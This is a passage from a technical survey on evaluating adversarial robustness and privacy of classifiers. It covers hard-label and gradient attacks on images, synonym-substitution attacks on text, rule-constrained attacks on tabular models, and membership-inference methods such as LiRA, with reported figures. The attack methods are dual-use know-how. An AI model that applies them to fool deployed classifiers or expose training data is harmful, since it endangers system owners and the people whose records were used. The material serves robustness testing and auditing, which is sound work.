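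Attackers can also save queries in other ways. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses gradients from surrogate models to improve the estimated direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the original image's own frequencies to choose a starting direction without using any queries, and the boundary is closer in that direction than in a random one. For targeted attacks, *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) recommends delaying gradient estimation until the image is close to a narrow part of the target region, because simpler moves make better use of the early queries.

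### Corners in a tree's boundary

The probe calculation assumes the boundary is flat over the probe distance. The estimated direction must also remain useful over the much longer step that follows. On a smooth network the boundary usually turns gradually, so both conditions can hold. A tree ensemble's boundary consists of flat pieces, each perpendicular to one feature's axis, with sharp corners where they meet. Near one piece, the estimate reflects only the feature whose threshold the point is touching.

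Suppose a tree mislabels an input only when x₁ and x₂ are both at least 0.5, and the original input is (0, 0). The nearest error is the corner at (0.5, 0.5), at an L2 distance of 0.71. If HopSkipJump has reached (0.5, 0.9), its probes detect the effect of x₁ but not of x₂. It increases x₁, searches back towards the original, and lands on the other side of the corner, where only x₂ matters. Even with perfect estimates, it zigzags between the two sides, and six rounds reduce the distance only from 1.03 to 0.81. On a model with the straight boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1, which has the same nearest point, six rounds from (0, 1) reduce the distance from 1.00 to 0.71.

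The L∞ version has another problem on trees. It moves every feature by the same amount, using only the signs of the gradient estimate, and those signs are random for features that are not at a split threshold.

HopSkipJump can break tree models if it has enough queries. Chen and colleagues attacked random forests on digits after using a cut-off to convert every pixel to black or white. With the cut-off at 0.1, about 96% of the altered images were within an L2 distance of 3 from the originals after 1,000 queries. With the cut-off at 0.5, the median distance fell to 3 after 3,000 queries, and a 99% success rate took 25,000. Boundary Attack's median distance was still 5 after 25,000 queries. The higher cut-off made the forest harder to fool, but a tester who stopped at 1,000 queries would have overestimated the improvement.

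### Plotting distance against queries

The tester should record the smallest successful change found so far for each input, and plot the median and quartiles across inputs against the number of queries. The count should include the queries for the starting point, the binary searches and the step-size checks. If the test has a fixed perturbation budget, the tester can plot robust accuracy instead, counting an input as robust until the attack finds an error within the budget.

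For a larger input, a tester can sensibly start by increasing the probes in proportion to d, so that 20 probes for 10 features become 166 for 83. For photographs this soon takes too many queries, and low-frequency probes are a better choice. The tester should then keep doubling the total query budget until the median changes little, for example by less than 5%, and report the change over the last doubling. If the curve is still falling when the queries run out, the result is only a loose upper bound on the distance.

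A flat curve can also mean that the search is stuck, so the tester should run a second attack that searches differently. With white-box access, the tester should also show the white-box result as a horizontal line on the same plot. A large gap between that line and the end of the curve means that the label-only attack has missed misclassified inputs closer to the original.

Curves of distance against query count are hard to compare across papers. For untargeted HopSkipJump on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 5,000 queries, Chen and colleagues report a median distance of 2.30, while Khine and colleagues report 5.84. Differences in the trained weights, images, starting points and software may explain some of the gap. Mahmood and Rathbun, who surveyed 20 black-box attacks, warn that results obtained under different constraints may not be comparable. They note that SurFree can fool a classifier with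 500 queries or fewer, but that count is of little use without the distance reached. To show that a new attack is more efficient, a tester should rerun the old one on the same model and images and plot both curves together.

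## Transformers on images, text and tables: what the gradient is taken with respect to

The attacks described so far treat an input as a list of numbers that can each change slightly. This suits vision transformers and convolutional networks equally well. It does not suit text, because a text model reads words from a fixed list, and only partly suits tables, where some columns hold categories and others depend on each other.

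### From pixels to patches

A typical vision transformer cuts a 224×224 colour image into 196 square patches of 16×16 pixels. Each patch x holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values. The model multiplies them by a learned matrix W and adds a vector p that marks the patch's position:

t = Wx + p

The result t, called a token, is the list of numbers that the later layers update. Cutting up the image loses no information and the multiplication is smooth, so the input gradient for the patch is Wᵀ∇ₜL. A tester can run FGSM, PGD or AutoAttack on the pixels with the same perturbation budget and step sizes as for a convolutional network.

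The gradient takes a different path through a transformer. In each attention layer, the model scores how relevant every token is to every other token. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and each token receives a weighted average of vectors, called values, computed from all the tokens. A change to a pixel can therefore alter the values or the weights. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) argues that ordinary gradient attacks work mainly by changing the values and barely affect the weights.

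If attention is split between two tokens whose scores differ by Δ, the larger weight is a = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), and its slope with respect to Δ is a(1 − a). The slope is 0.105 at Δ = 2 but only 2 × 10⁻⁹ at Δ = 20. An attacker who closed the gap of 20 would shift much of the attention to the other token, yet the gradient at the starting point barely reflects this, much as the slope of a decision tree doesn't reveal a nearby threshold. *Give Me Your Attention* adds loss terms that reward the attack for drawing attention to an altered patch, which strengthened gradient attacks on several vision transformers.

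Attacks that target attention can change which type of model looks more robust. *Patch-Fool* (2022) found that vision transformers were consistently more robust than convolutional networks of similar complexity under existing attacks, but more vulnerable under an attack that targeted attention.

### A transformer and a convolutional network under the same attack

Early comparisons also disagreed about ordinary pixel attacks. *MIMIR* (2023) describes work by Bhojanapalli and colleagues in which residual networks were more robust than transformers of the same size under FGSM but less robust under PGD. Other comparisons used large transformers and small convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues matched the models more closely in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021). They compared DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about 22 million parameters, with ResNet-50, a convolutional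 network with about 25 million, and trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs. With ordinary training, the two models reached almost the same accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9%.

At an L∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, AutoAttack left the transformer with 22.1% robust accuracy and the convolutional network with 17.8%. At 4/255, both fell to 0%. A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would have reported an advantage of little practical use for the transformer.

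Bai and colleagues then trained both networks on images altered by a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255. They also tested a version of ResNet-50 with GELU, the smoother unit that transformers use, in place of ReLU. The accuracies below are percentages at a test budget of 4/255.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ReLU | 66.77 | 38.70 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
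| ResNet-50, GELU | 67.38 | 44.01 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S, GELU | 66.50 | 43.95 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

The transformer's eight-point lead under 100-step PGD disappeared when the convolutional network also used GELU units. Under AutoAttack, the remaining difference was 0.01 points, or five of the 50,000 test images. The gap between 100-step PGD and AutoAttack was 4.8 points for both GELU networks, so PGD did not overstate the transformer's robustness more than the convolutional network's.

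Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with a different optimiser from ResNet-50's and with strong data augmentation, such as blending two images. They had to introduce the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs; otherwise, DeiT-S reached only about 4% robust accuracy under five-step PGD. ResNet-50's training became unstable or collapsed with the transformer's optimiser or augmentation. The experiment therefore uses a training recipe that works for each architecture, which is probably fairer than training both with a recipe that suits only one.

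Augmentation mattered more in a different test, where the attacker pasted up to four textured patches over at most 10% of the image. The ordinary DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with two of DeiT-S's augmentation methods, one of which pastes part of one training image into another, raised its accuracy to 52.4%.

*In Transformer We Trust?*, a February 2026 review, likewise attributes many early claims of transformer robustness to unfair comparisons, and reports that strong PGD attacks reduce robust accuracy to near zero on both transformers and convolutional networks. It also reports that adversarial images made for convolutional networks often fail on transformers, and vice versa. A surrogate attack on a transformer should therefore include at least one transformer surrogate, since without one a failed attack is weak evidence that the transformer is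 robust.

Label-only attacks can also give misleading results. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) found that several attacks developed for convolutional networks made transformers look more robust than the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and VGG16. The paper attributes this to the attacks ignoring how sensitive transformers are to patch-by-patch changes.

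### Rounding errors inside attention

When a network is confident, rounding in its output softmax can corrupt the gradient. Transformers also have a softmax in every attention layer, and Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, argue that rounding there masks the gradient and makes standard attacks too weak. They found that the gap between the two largest attention scores could reach the hundreds in the last layer of an ordinary vision transformer. To correct this, they multiply the scores in each layer by a factor, chosen by optimisation on the training data, before running the attack.

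At a budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 transformer had 59.12% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD, 54.24% under PGD on the rescaled network, and 53.14% under AutoAttack on the original network. PGD on the original network therefore overstated robustness by about six points, but PGD on the rescaled network did not lower accuracy more than AutoAttack did, on this network or any other in the comparison. The results do not show that AutoAttack overstates transformer robustness. Running AutoAttack on the rescaled networks would test this more directly, but Jain and Dutta's main comparison does not include it.

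The rescaled figure also needs care because it comes from a slightly different model. Rescaling attention scores can change the network's decisions, unlike rescaling the final logits. For example, two attention scores that differ by 2 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, but multiplying the scores by 0.01 makes the weights almost equal. Jain and Dutta explain in their supplement that the attacker receives the network with the new factors already fixed, so some of the drop may come from the rescaled network being easier to fool. A cleaner test would use the rescaled network only to compute the altered images, then classify them with the original network, as BPDA does with its smooth approximations.

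Testing with large budgets gives better evidence of masking. Jain and Dutta ran 20-step PGD with budgets up to 100/255, close to the 128/255 that would let an attacker turn any image plain grey, and some images were still classified correctly. With rescaling, accuracy reached zero at about 60/255. At the usual budget, running PGD for 1,000 steps did not close the gap between the two attacks.

Rounding may be only part of the explanation. Exact arithmetic would correct the gradient of a saturated output softmax. But in an attention layer, the gradient through the weights really is tiny while the gradient through the values keeps its normal size, so more precise arithmetic would hardly change the attack's direction. Rescaling may help because it makes the attention weights respond over longer distances. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) used BPDA as a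 further check for masking in the attention layers.

### Text has no small step

A text classifier uses a table to convert each word or word fragment into an embedding, a vector of learned numbers. The loss has a gradient with respect to the embedding but not the word itself, because words are discrete, with no intermediate values between "good" and "fine".

Suppose a film-review classifier has two-dimensional word embeddings, "good" is at (1.0, 0.5), and the gradient of the loss there is (−2, 1). Moving each coordinate by 0.05 in the direction of the gradient's sign gives (0.95, 0.55). No word has that embedding, and the nearest one is still "good", so converting back to text undoes the step. A larger step might land near another word, but that word could have an unrelated meaning.

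HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the gradient to rank whole substitutions instead. HotFlip was mainly an attack on individual characters, but the same formula works for words. If word a has embedding e_a and its possible replacement b has embedding e_b, the estimated rise in loss is

score(a → b) = ∇L · (e_b − e_a)

| Replacement for "good" | Embedding | Change | Score |
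|---|---|---|---|
| great | (1.2, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.1) | −0.3 |
| fine | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| decent | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0) | 1.0 |
| bad | (−1.0, 0.2) | (−2.0, −0.3) | 3.7 |

One gradient computation is enough to score every replacement at every position. These scores are estimates, and they are least reliable for words whose embeddings are far from the original's, because the loss may curve over that distance. The tester should therefore run the best few candidates through the classifier and keep the one that raises the loss most. For a linear spam filter, the same calculation gives the exact change in the filter's score, so choosing the best replacements one at a time is an exact attack, like the L0 attack on logistic regression.

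"Bad" has the highest score in the table, but it reverses the review's meaning, so a classifier that then calls the review negative is right. Changing a single word can be enough to reverse the meaning, whereas an image change within a budget of 8/255 is very unlikely to do so. A text budget therefore needs both a limit on the number or share of changed words and a check that the correct label has stayed the same. A limit on embedding distance is a poor substitute for this check, because words with opposite meanings often occur in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings.

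The number of changed words works like an L0 budget, and exhaustive search is just as hard. In a 215-word review with 50 possible synonyms for each word, there are about 10¹⁸ ways to change five words, so a greedy search can easily miss one that works.

### The queries and the readers

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) presented TextFooler, an attack that needs only the classifier's output scores. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much the score for the correct label falls. Starting with the word that caused the largest drop, it then tries synonyms, rejecting any that have the wrong part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to a separate language model.

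On IMDB film reviews, this attack cut the accuracy of BERT, a transformer, from about 91% to about 14%, so it succeeded on roughly 85% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly. It changed about 6% of the words and used about 1,100 queries per review. The reviews averaged 215 words, so the attack used about 215 queries to delete each word once and the remaining 900 or so to try synonyms for the roughly 13 words it changed. A query budget for text should therefore depend on the length of the text and the number of synonyms tried, not on the dimension of the embedding, which may be in the hundreds.

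Jin and colleagues asked people to label a sample of original and altered texts. For short film reviews, the original and altered versions got the same label 92% of the time. This suggests that most of the successful attacks were real errors by the classifier, though a tester should exclude texts whose human label changed from the count of successes.

A later human evaluation in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris et al., 2020) found that texts altered by two synonym attacks often did not preserve the original meaning, and that 38% contained new grammatical errors. When Morris and colleagues tightened the automatic checks to match people's judgements, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. The classifiers may still not be robust, because a better search might find substitutions that pass the stricter checks. A success rate for text is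 therefore hard to interpret without the similarity threshold and the results of a human check. This is less of a problem for image attacks, where a norm bound set in advance largely determines how similar the altered image must be to the original.

### Tables with rules

The attacks on phishing and network data described earlier could change each column independently. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) requires every altered record to be one that could exist. Its rules specify which columns the attacker may change, each column's range and type (continuous, whole-number or categorical), and how columns relate to each other.

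An earlier version of the work, by Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, gives an example from credit scoring: an applicant's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. The attack turns this rule into a penalty,

max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

which is 0 for a valid record and 2 for a record with seven open accounts out of five. For a rule that requires two quantities to be equal, the penalty is the absolute difference between them. The attack maximises the model's loss minus the sum of all the penalties, so the gradient pushes the record towards an error and towards validity at the same time.

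The gradient part, CAPGD, takes its momentum and adaptive step size from Auto-PGD. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget. After each step, it recalculates any column that a rule defines exactly, such as one that must be the ratio of two others. This recalculation comes after the projection, so a tester should check the final record against the budget again.

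CAPGD replaced CPGD, an attack that used the same penalties but made no repairs during the search and shrank its steps on a fixed schedule. CPGD never lowered accuracy by more than five points. This may be largely because of its step sizes, which start at ε/10 and fall tenfold at each of seven stages. If CPGD runs for ten iterations, CAPGD's default, and each gradient has length 1, the steps add up to only about 11% of the budget ε.

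When CAPGD fails on a record, the full attack, CAA, runs an evolutionary search called MOEVA, which keeps a population of altered records and combines and mutates them. It selects the records that best combine a low probability for the correct class, a small change and few broken rules. MOEVA needs only the model's output, so it also works on decision trees. Running CAPGD first saves time. On one phishing model, CAA took 17 seconds and MOEVA alone took 75.

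Simonetto and colleagues tested five deep architectures on four datasets, with an L2 budget of 0.5. URL contains phishing links and has 63 columns, with 14 rules relating columns to each other. CTU contains botnet traffic and has 360 such rules. LCLD contains loan applications, and WIDS contains records of intensive-care patients. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, RLN uses a special form of regularisation, STG learns which columns to use, and VIME learns partly from unlabelled data. Each cell gives accuracy before and after CAA, in percent.

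| Model | URL | LCLD | CTU | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 → 8.9 | 69.5 → 7.9 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 75.5 → 45.9 |
| RLN | 94.4 → 10.8 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 97.8 → 94.0 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| VIME | 92.5 → 49.5 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| STG | 93.3 → 58.0 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 77.6 → 63.8 |
| TabNet | 93.4 → 11.0 | 67.4 → 0.4 | 96.1 → 0.0 | 79.7 → 5.3 |

On CTU, CAPGD did not fool any of the five models on any record, so a tester using only gradients would have called them all robust. MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy to 0%. Doubling MOEVA's search from 100 to 200 iterations brought RLN and VIME below 40%, and 1,000 iterations brought both to zero. Only TabTransformer and STG withstood MOEVA. More gradient steps and a larger ε made little difference, which suggests that the rules limited the attack more than the distance did.

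The accuracies cover only the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing links or rejected loans. A model that assigned every record to that class would score 100%, with or without an attack. After adversarial training, TabNet's clean accuracy by this measure was 99.5% on URL and 98.4% on WIDS, but 0.0% on LCLD and 0.2% on CTU. These extremes suggest that some of the models gave nearly every record the same label. Such a test should also report the false-alarm rate on the other class.

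If the data store a category as several yes-or-no columns, switching categories changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which is an L2 distance of about 1.41. An L2 budget of 0.5 on that scale would forbid every switch. Testers should either measure category changes separately or state how the distance treats them.

### Foundation models for tables

TabPFN and TabICL are transformers pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. To classify a new record, the model takes as input the record and a table of labelled examples, called the context, and predicts the label without further training. The attacker can take the gradient with respect to the new record while keeping the context and the weights fixed.

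Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran CAA on both models, with contexts of up to 10,000 examples. They compared the two with XGBoost, a random forest and the five deep models on three of the same datasets. The table cells give accuracy on clean records, under CAPGD and under CAA. CAPGD cannot run on trees, so they attacked the tree models only with MOEVA.

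| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 / 22.4 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 47.6 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 49.2 / 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 18.5 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 82.9 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 38.2 / 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 / – / 10.3 | 97.4 / – / 16.3 | 80.4 / – / 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 / – / 27.5 | 95.9 / – / 48.3 | 49.3 / – / 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 / 56.1 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 71.5 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 64.2 / 63.6 |

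The foundation models were about as easy to fool as XGBoost and much easier to fool than STG. The gradient attack CAPGD again fell far short of CAA against TabICL on URL, where the model still detected 82.9% of the phishing links under CAPGD but only 20.2% under CAA.

Even the CAA figures overstate robustness in places. Djilani and colleagues tested each model on the records altered to fool the other models. On LCLD, records made to fool VIME reduced the random forest to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% under the direct attack. The random forest had looked considerably more robust than XGBoost, but VIME's records reduced XGBoost to 10.2%, so the random forest is slightly less robust on these lower figures. On URL, records made to fool RLN reduced TabICL to 17.5%, below the 20.3% that the direct attack reached in that comparison, even though the direct attack had full access to TabICL.

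The search had not converged on every dataset. The main results use 100 iterations of MOEVA, but on URL the robust accuracy of both foundation models more than halved between 50 and 200 iterations. For the trees on URL and WIDS, where the rules are linear, a tester could add the rules to Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed integer program to get exact results instead of upper bounds.

The context adds a setting that other classifiers do not have. On LCLD, TabPFNv2's robust accuracy fell sharply as the context grew, while TabICL's hardly changed. Replacing context examples with adversarial ones, without changing the weights, raised robust accuracy on LCLD from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. A robustness figure for such a model therefore applies only to the context used in the test, which the tester should publish or describe. Djilani and colleagues also ran each model with one preprocessing variant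 instead of the default four. An attack on the default version would need to account for all four.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets under eight kinds of interference, some of which poison the data instead of altering the record to be classified. TabPFN had the higher average score under all eight, but it also led by 0.026 on clean data, and its lead shrank under five of the eight. Most of its advantage may therefore reflect better performance on clean data, and the study does not contradict the CAA results.

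### Settings for each kind of input

| Setting | Images | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Use directly on pixels | Use to rank substitutions | Use on numeric columns, with penalties for broken rules |
| Budget | Keep the norm and ε for the same image size | Limit changed words and check the label | Keep a norm on scaled columns, and require a valid record |
| Step size | Keep Auto-PGD's schedule | None | Keep an adaptive schedule, and repair after each step |
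| Extra search | Add Square Attack and an attack on attention | Try several candidates at each position | Add an evolutionary search and records that fooled other models |

The number of iterations carries over least well. On images, 100 gradient steps are usually enough to show whether more would help. On text and tables, the tester should keep doubling the number of substitutions tried or generations searched until the success rate levels off. The tester should count only altered inputs that pass the label check or the table's rules.

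## Membership inference on image networks: from average accuracy to low false-positive rates

The simplest membership inference attack needs only the predicted label. Models usually classify their training records more accurately than new ones, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model gets the label right. If half the candidates are members, the share of correct guesses is

balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

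because the attack is right about the members that the model classifies correctly and the non-members that it misclassifies. Its advantage over chance comes entirely from the gap between the two accuracies, hence the name "gap attack".

The gap attack flags an example as a member if the network classifies it correctly. Against a network with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy, the attack has a balanced accuracy of 60%, but it flags 80% of non-members as well as every member. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, it flags all 100 along with 7,920 non-members, so only about 1.2% of the candidates it flags are members. Flagging candidates at random would be correct 1% of the time.

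The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that an attack detects, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Here the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 80%, and the gap attack has no setting that would make it label fewer examples as members.

### Loss thresholds and the first shadow models

Yeom and colleagues (2018) used the model's loss instead of its predicted label, and classed any record with a loss below a single threshold as a member. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* shows that lowering the threshold does not make this attack reliable on a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%, but only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest losses were members, and none of the 1% with the highest losses were. Because the network fits nearly all its training images, a high loss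 is good evidence that an image is new. Many new images are also easy to classify, so a low loss is only weak evidence of membership.

Shokri and colleagues (2017) introduced shadow models. They trained these models on known subsets of similar data, collected the models' outputs on members and non-members, and trained another network to tell the two sets of outputs apart. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) argues that this last network mostly learns a loss threshold indirectly. On a small convolutional network of the same design as Shokri and colleagues', a plain loss threshold reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with their reported 73.9%.

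Balanced accuracy is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while another has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first exposes anyone. The AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, has a similar fault, because it averages over false-positive rates far too high to be useful to an attacker. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* therefore recommends reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1%.

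### Leakage from linear models and trees

Sablayrolles and colleagues ran the same two simple attacks on models of very different sizes. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Model | Data or training | Gap attack | Loss threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 400 images, half for training | 52.1 | 54.4 |
| Logistic regression, two classes | 6,000 images, half for training | 50.7 | 51.0 |
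| ResNet-101, ImageNet | No augmentation | 76.3 | 90.4 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | Random flips and crops | 65.4 | 68.0 |

Logistic regression leaked much less than ResNet-101, and even less with more training images. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model family, because logistic regression separated trucks from boats using features from a pretrained network, while ResNet-101 learned 1,000 classes from raw pixels. The augmentation rows show that the training procedure alone can change the attack's accuracy by more than 20 points.

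A decision tree leaks membership through its output, which gives the share of each class among the training records in the same leaf as the queried record. If a leaf holds 50 links, 45 of them phishing, the output for phishing is 0.90. Removing one phishing link while keeping the same splits lowers it to 44/49, or 0.898, a change too small to reveal anything. If a leaf holds one phishing link and one legitimate link, removing the phishing link lowers the output from 0.5 to 0. A tree grown until every leaf contains a single class has 100% training accuracy, so the gap attack's advantage is half the tree's test error. Requiring more records in each leaf reduces this leak.

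In a random forest, each tree usually trains on a sample drawn with replacement, which includes about 63% of the training records. Suppose a phishing link is wrongly labeled "legitimate" in the training set. If the trees are fully grown, the roughly 63% of trees that trained on this link will label it legitimate, giving that label a score of about 0.63 even if no other tree does. A forest trained without the link might give that label a score near 0, so a score of 0.63 would be strong evidence that the link was in the training set. For an ordinary legitimate link, the same score would be unusually low for a member of the training set.

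### LiRA step by step

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which measures how surprising a model's score is for the particular record being tested.

1. Train N shadow models, each on a random half of the available records, so that every record is in about half of the training sets.
2. For the record in question, take the probability p that each shadow model gives the correct label, and convert it to log-odds, φ = log(p/(1 − p)).
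3. Fit one Gaussian to the log-odds from the models that trained on the record (the IN models) and another to those from the models that did not (the OUT models).
4. Compute φ on the target model, and divide the IN density at that value by the OUT density.
5. Answer "member" if this ratio exceeds a threshold.

The same shadow models serve for every record in the pool. LiRA converts probabilities to log-odds because probabilities pile up near 0 and 1, where a Gaussian fits badly. For example, 0.99 and 0.9999 become 4.6 and 9.2. If p rounds to 1, the log-odds become infinite, so LiRA adds up the probabilities of the other classes instead of computing 1 − p. That doesn't help with a fully grown decision tree, whose outputs are exactly 0 or 1. The tester needs a different distribution for such a tree, such as the frequency of each output among the IN trees and among the OUT trees.

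The numbers in this example are invented. The target model gives two images a probability of 0.9975 for their correct labels, so φ is about 6 for both. The shadow models give the following results, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Image | IN mean | OUT mean | IN density at 6 | OUT density at 6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 5 (1) | 0 (2) | 0.242 | 0.0022 | 109 |
| Easy | 7 (1) | 6.5 (1) | 0.242 | 0.352 | 0.69 |

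Both images have a loss of 0.0025, so any single loss threshold classifies them the same way. LiRA gives strong evidence that the unusual image is a member and slight evidence that the easy one is not.

Training IN models requires knowing in advance which records to test. An offline version of LiRA uses only OUT models and computes the chance that a non-member would score at least this high. In the example, that chance is 0.13% for the unusual image and 69% for the easy one.

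### Members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* compares LiRA with earlier attacks, using 256 shadow models. All figures are percentages. The third row uses a method from Sablayrolles and colleagues that sets each record's threshold between the average IN and OUT losses.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, balanced accuracy | CIFAR-10, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100, balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
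|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom) | 59.4 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| Shadow models (Shokri) | 59.6 | 0.3 | 74.5 | 1.6 |
| Per-record threshold | 56.3 | 1.7 | 69.1 | 7.4 |
| LiRA | 63.8 | 8.4 | 82.6 | 27.6 |

The per-record threshold has the lowest balanced accuracy in the table, yet it identifies far more members at a low FPR than the two older attacks. On CIFAR-10, with 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, LiRA correctly identifies about 2,100 members and mislabels about 25 non-members as members.

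At an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA still found 2.2% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100. An FPR this low is hard to measure, because a single false positive among 25,000 non-members already gives an FPR of 0.004%. With only one model, the tester therefore has to set the threshold above every non-member's score.

The ImageNet test used 64 shadow models and a ResNet-50 trained on half the images. Across all its datasets, the paper reports TPRs of 0.1% to 10% at an FPR of 0.001%. At low FPRs, the ImageNet model was harder to attack than the CIFAR-10 model, so its TPR was probably between about 0.1% and 2.2%. But its test accuracy was only 65%, compared with 90% for CIFAR-10, so the gap attack would have worked better on the ImageNet model. Some CIFAR-10 networks with identical accuracy gaps differed a hundredfold in vulnerability to LiRA.

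In an ablation on CIFAR-10, a plain loss threshold found no members at an FPR of 0.1%. Using per-record thresholds raised the TPR to 1.7%, adding log-odds and Gaussians raised it to 5.6%, and querying 18 flipped and shifted copies of each image brought it to 8.4%. Without per-record thresholds, log-odds and extra queries reached only 0.1%, which is no better than chance. Using more than 64 shadow models helped little. With fewer than 64, estimating one variance for all members and one for all non-members worked better than estimating a variance for each record.

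The shadow models do not have to match the target exactly. Against a ResNet-34, LiRA's TPR fell only from 5% to 4% when the shadow models were ResNet-18s or ResNet-50s. Guessing the target's data augmentation wrong weakened the attack more than guessing its architecture or optimiser wrong.

### Whether the weights reveal more than the loss

A white-box attacker can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Nasr and colleagues built an attack using such signals in 2019. In the LiRA paper, adding the size of this gradient to the attack improved the AUC but not the TPR at low FPRs. For logistic regression, the gradient's size adds little because it equals (1 − p) times the length of the record, and a black-box attacker with the model's scores already knows both.

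Sablayrolles and colleagues argue that an ideal attacker needs only the loss. They assume that training produces weights θ with a probability proportional to

exp(−(1/T) · Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ)), summed over the training records zᵢ

where ℓ is the loss and T measures how random the training is. To test record z₁, the attacker compares the probability of the observed weights with and without z₁ in the training set. The losses on all the other records cancel, which leaves

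log-ratio = (τ(z₁) − ℓ(θ, z₁))/T

Here τ(z₁) is a typical loss on z₁ for models that did not train on it. The weights affect the result only through the loss on z₁, so an attacker who knows that loss gains nothing from white-box access. Because τ depends on z₁, the threshold has to differ between records.

Sablayrolles and colleagues nevertheless built an attack that uses the weights. It trains a second model on separate data, calculates how a training step on z₁ would move that model's weights, and checks whether the target's weights differ from them in the same direction. On logistic regression with 400 images, the attack was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for a single loss threshold. This is consistent with their theory, because a single threshold is not the ideal black-box attack. The weight comparison doesn't carry over to neural networks, because two networks can compute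 the same function with their channels in a different order, so their weights can't be compared directly.

The theory's weak point is its assumption about training. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, point out that ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes steps of finite size, and that the probability of reaching given weights then also depends on the curvature of the loss. They derive a white-box attack, the Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA). Leaving out two small regularisation terms, its score is

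ℓ/(1 + μ) − (1/λ) · [ (1/n)‖H⁻¹g‖² + 2(H⁻¹G)·(H⁻¹g) ]

where λ is the learning rate, μ the momentum, n the number of training records, and g the gradient of the loss on z₁. G is the sum of the gradients on all the other training records, divided by n. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights, and H⁻¹g estimates how far z₁ pulls the weights.

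If z₁ was in the training set and training has converged, the gradients of the other records must cancel that of z₁, so G ≈ −g/n. The bracketed term is then −(1/n)‖H⁻¹g‖², which raises the score. If z₁ was not in the training set, G ≈ 0, so the bracketed term is positive and the score falls.

Computing G requires all the other training records, so IHA is a tool for auditors. Suri and colleagues report that it becomes much weaker without this knowledge, but it needs no shadow models. The table shows the TPR, in percent, of IHA and of LiRA with 127 shadow models, at an FPR of 0.1%.

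| Model | Task | LiRA | IHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Odd or even digits | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Two-layer network, 6 hidden units | Types of clothing | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Two-layer network, 32 hidden units | Shoppers' purchase records | 0.98 | 7.52 |

The only large gain was on the purchase records. On logistic regression, where the theory's assumptions fit best, IHA was slightly weaker than LiRA.

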